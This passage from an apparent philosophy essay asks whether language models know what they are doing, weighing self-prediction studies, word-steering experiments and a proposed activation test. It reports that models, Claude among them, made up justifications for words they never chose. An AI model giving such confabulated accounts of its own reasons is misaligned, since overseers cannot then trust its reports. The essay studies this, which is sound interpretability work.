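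Binder and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the generally more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old, although that training did not include the new answers to hypothetical questions about what it would do. They suggest that a model works out internally what it would say and then reads off the property it was asked about.

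Lindsey reports an objection from Song and colleagues. Models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most. GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two are very different. A near copy of Llama might have predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself, in which case Llama's success would not require special access to its own states.

The models also had trouble with predictions that depended on a longer text, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues normally compared predictions with what the model wrote when it always chose its most probable token, so randomness in choosing tokens doesn't explain this failure. The model may not have settled on a name until it reached that point in the story, or it may have been unable to work through enough of the story in advance.

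Many novelists start writing without knowing their heroine's name, so a model that does the same may still intend something when it writes. But not knowing the name is a reason to doubt that the model knows what a story will contain before writing it. Models that reason in writing before they answer could choose a name first and keep to it, but they could then read the name in their notes.

Predicting one's own behavior isn't the same as intending it, either, as the example of Anna's love affair showed. A model could correctly predict that its next story will contain a caged bird even while trying to leave one out, just as a smoker can predict her next cigarette while trying to quit.

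### Practical knowledge or a stored prediction

Lindsey suggests that models detect unintended words by comparing the text with their earlier predictions. This ability would have an ordinary explanation, since knowing how unlikely the last word was helps a model predict the next one. If this is the whole mechanism, a model that reports that "bread" was unintended has only checked the word against a prediction, which seems to be less than what Anscombe meant by practical knowledge.

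Making a comparison isn't the problem. People also have to hear a slip of the tongue before they can correct it, and they may detect it by comparing what they hear with what they were going to say. It also doesn't matter that Llama seems to make the comparison only when asked. A woman absorbed in her writing may not think about what she is doing until a visitor asks, but she still knows the answer.

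The more important question is whether the stored prediction is an intention. Models also predict words in other people's text, and a prediction about what a user will type next has no effect on what the user types. In the model's own turn, the prediction determines how likely each word is to appear, so it functions partly as an intention. But when asked later whether a word was intended, a model may treat both kinds of prediction alike. Lindsey's experiment could be repeated with the odd word in a user's message, asking the model whether the user had meant to type it. If steering towards "bread" made the model just as likely to say that the user had meant it, the model would be judging whether the word was to be expected, and its answers about its own words would not show special knowledge of what it was doing.

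Anscombe's account also connects knowing what one is doing with knowing why, and the evidence on knowing why is the worst for models. Claude justified words it had never chosen, and the models with the secret choice justified whichever one the draw produced. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, human explanations can be just as unreliable, but a person who gets her motives wrong can usually still say that she was writing about a cold house. The results for models mostly concern single words, short openings and simple preferences, and none tests whether a model knows what a sentence is for.

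The knocking pipe would allow a stricter test. Researchers could let a model write "her heart knocked like a", find a case where its activations clearly favour "pipe", and insert "drum", which fits the sentence about as well, so a reader would see nothing wrong. If the model regularly said it had meant "pipe" rather than "drum", and stopped doing so when researchers had steered it towards "drum" beforehand, it would know which word it had been about to write. Researchers could then ask what the pipe was meant to do, and suppress whatever in the model's activations represents the cold house. If the model's answer changed along with its choice of word, it would be drawing on the state that had guided the sentence. If it still said that the pipe suits the cold house after the house had stopped influencing the choice, its explanation would be made up.
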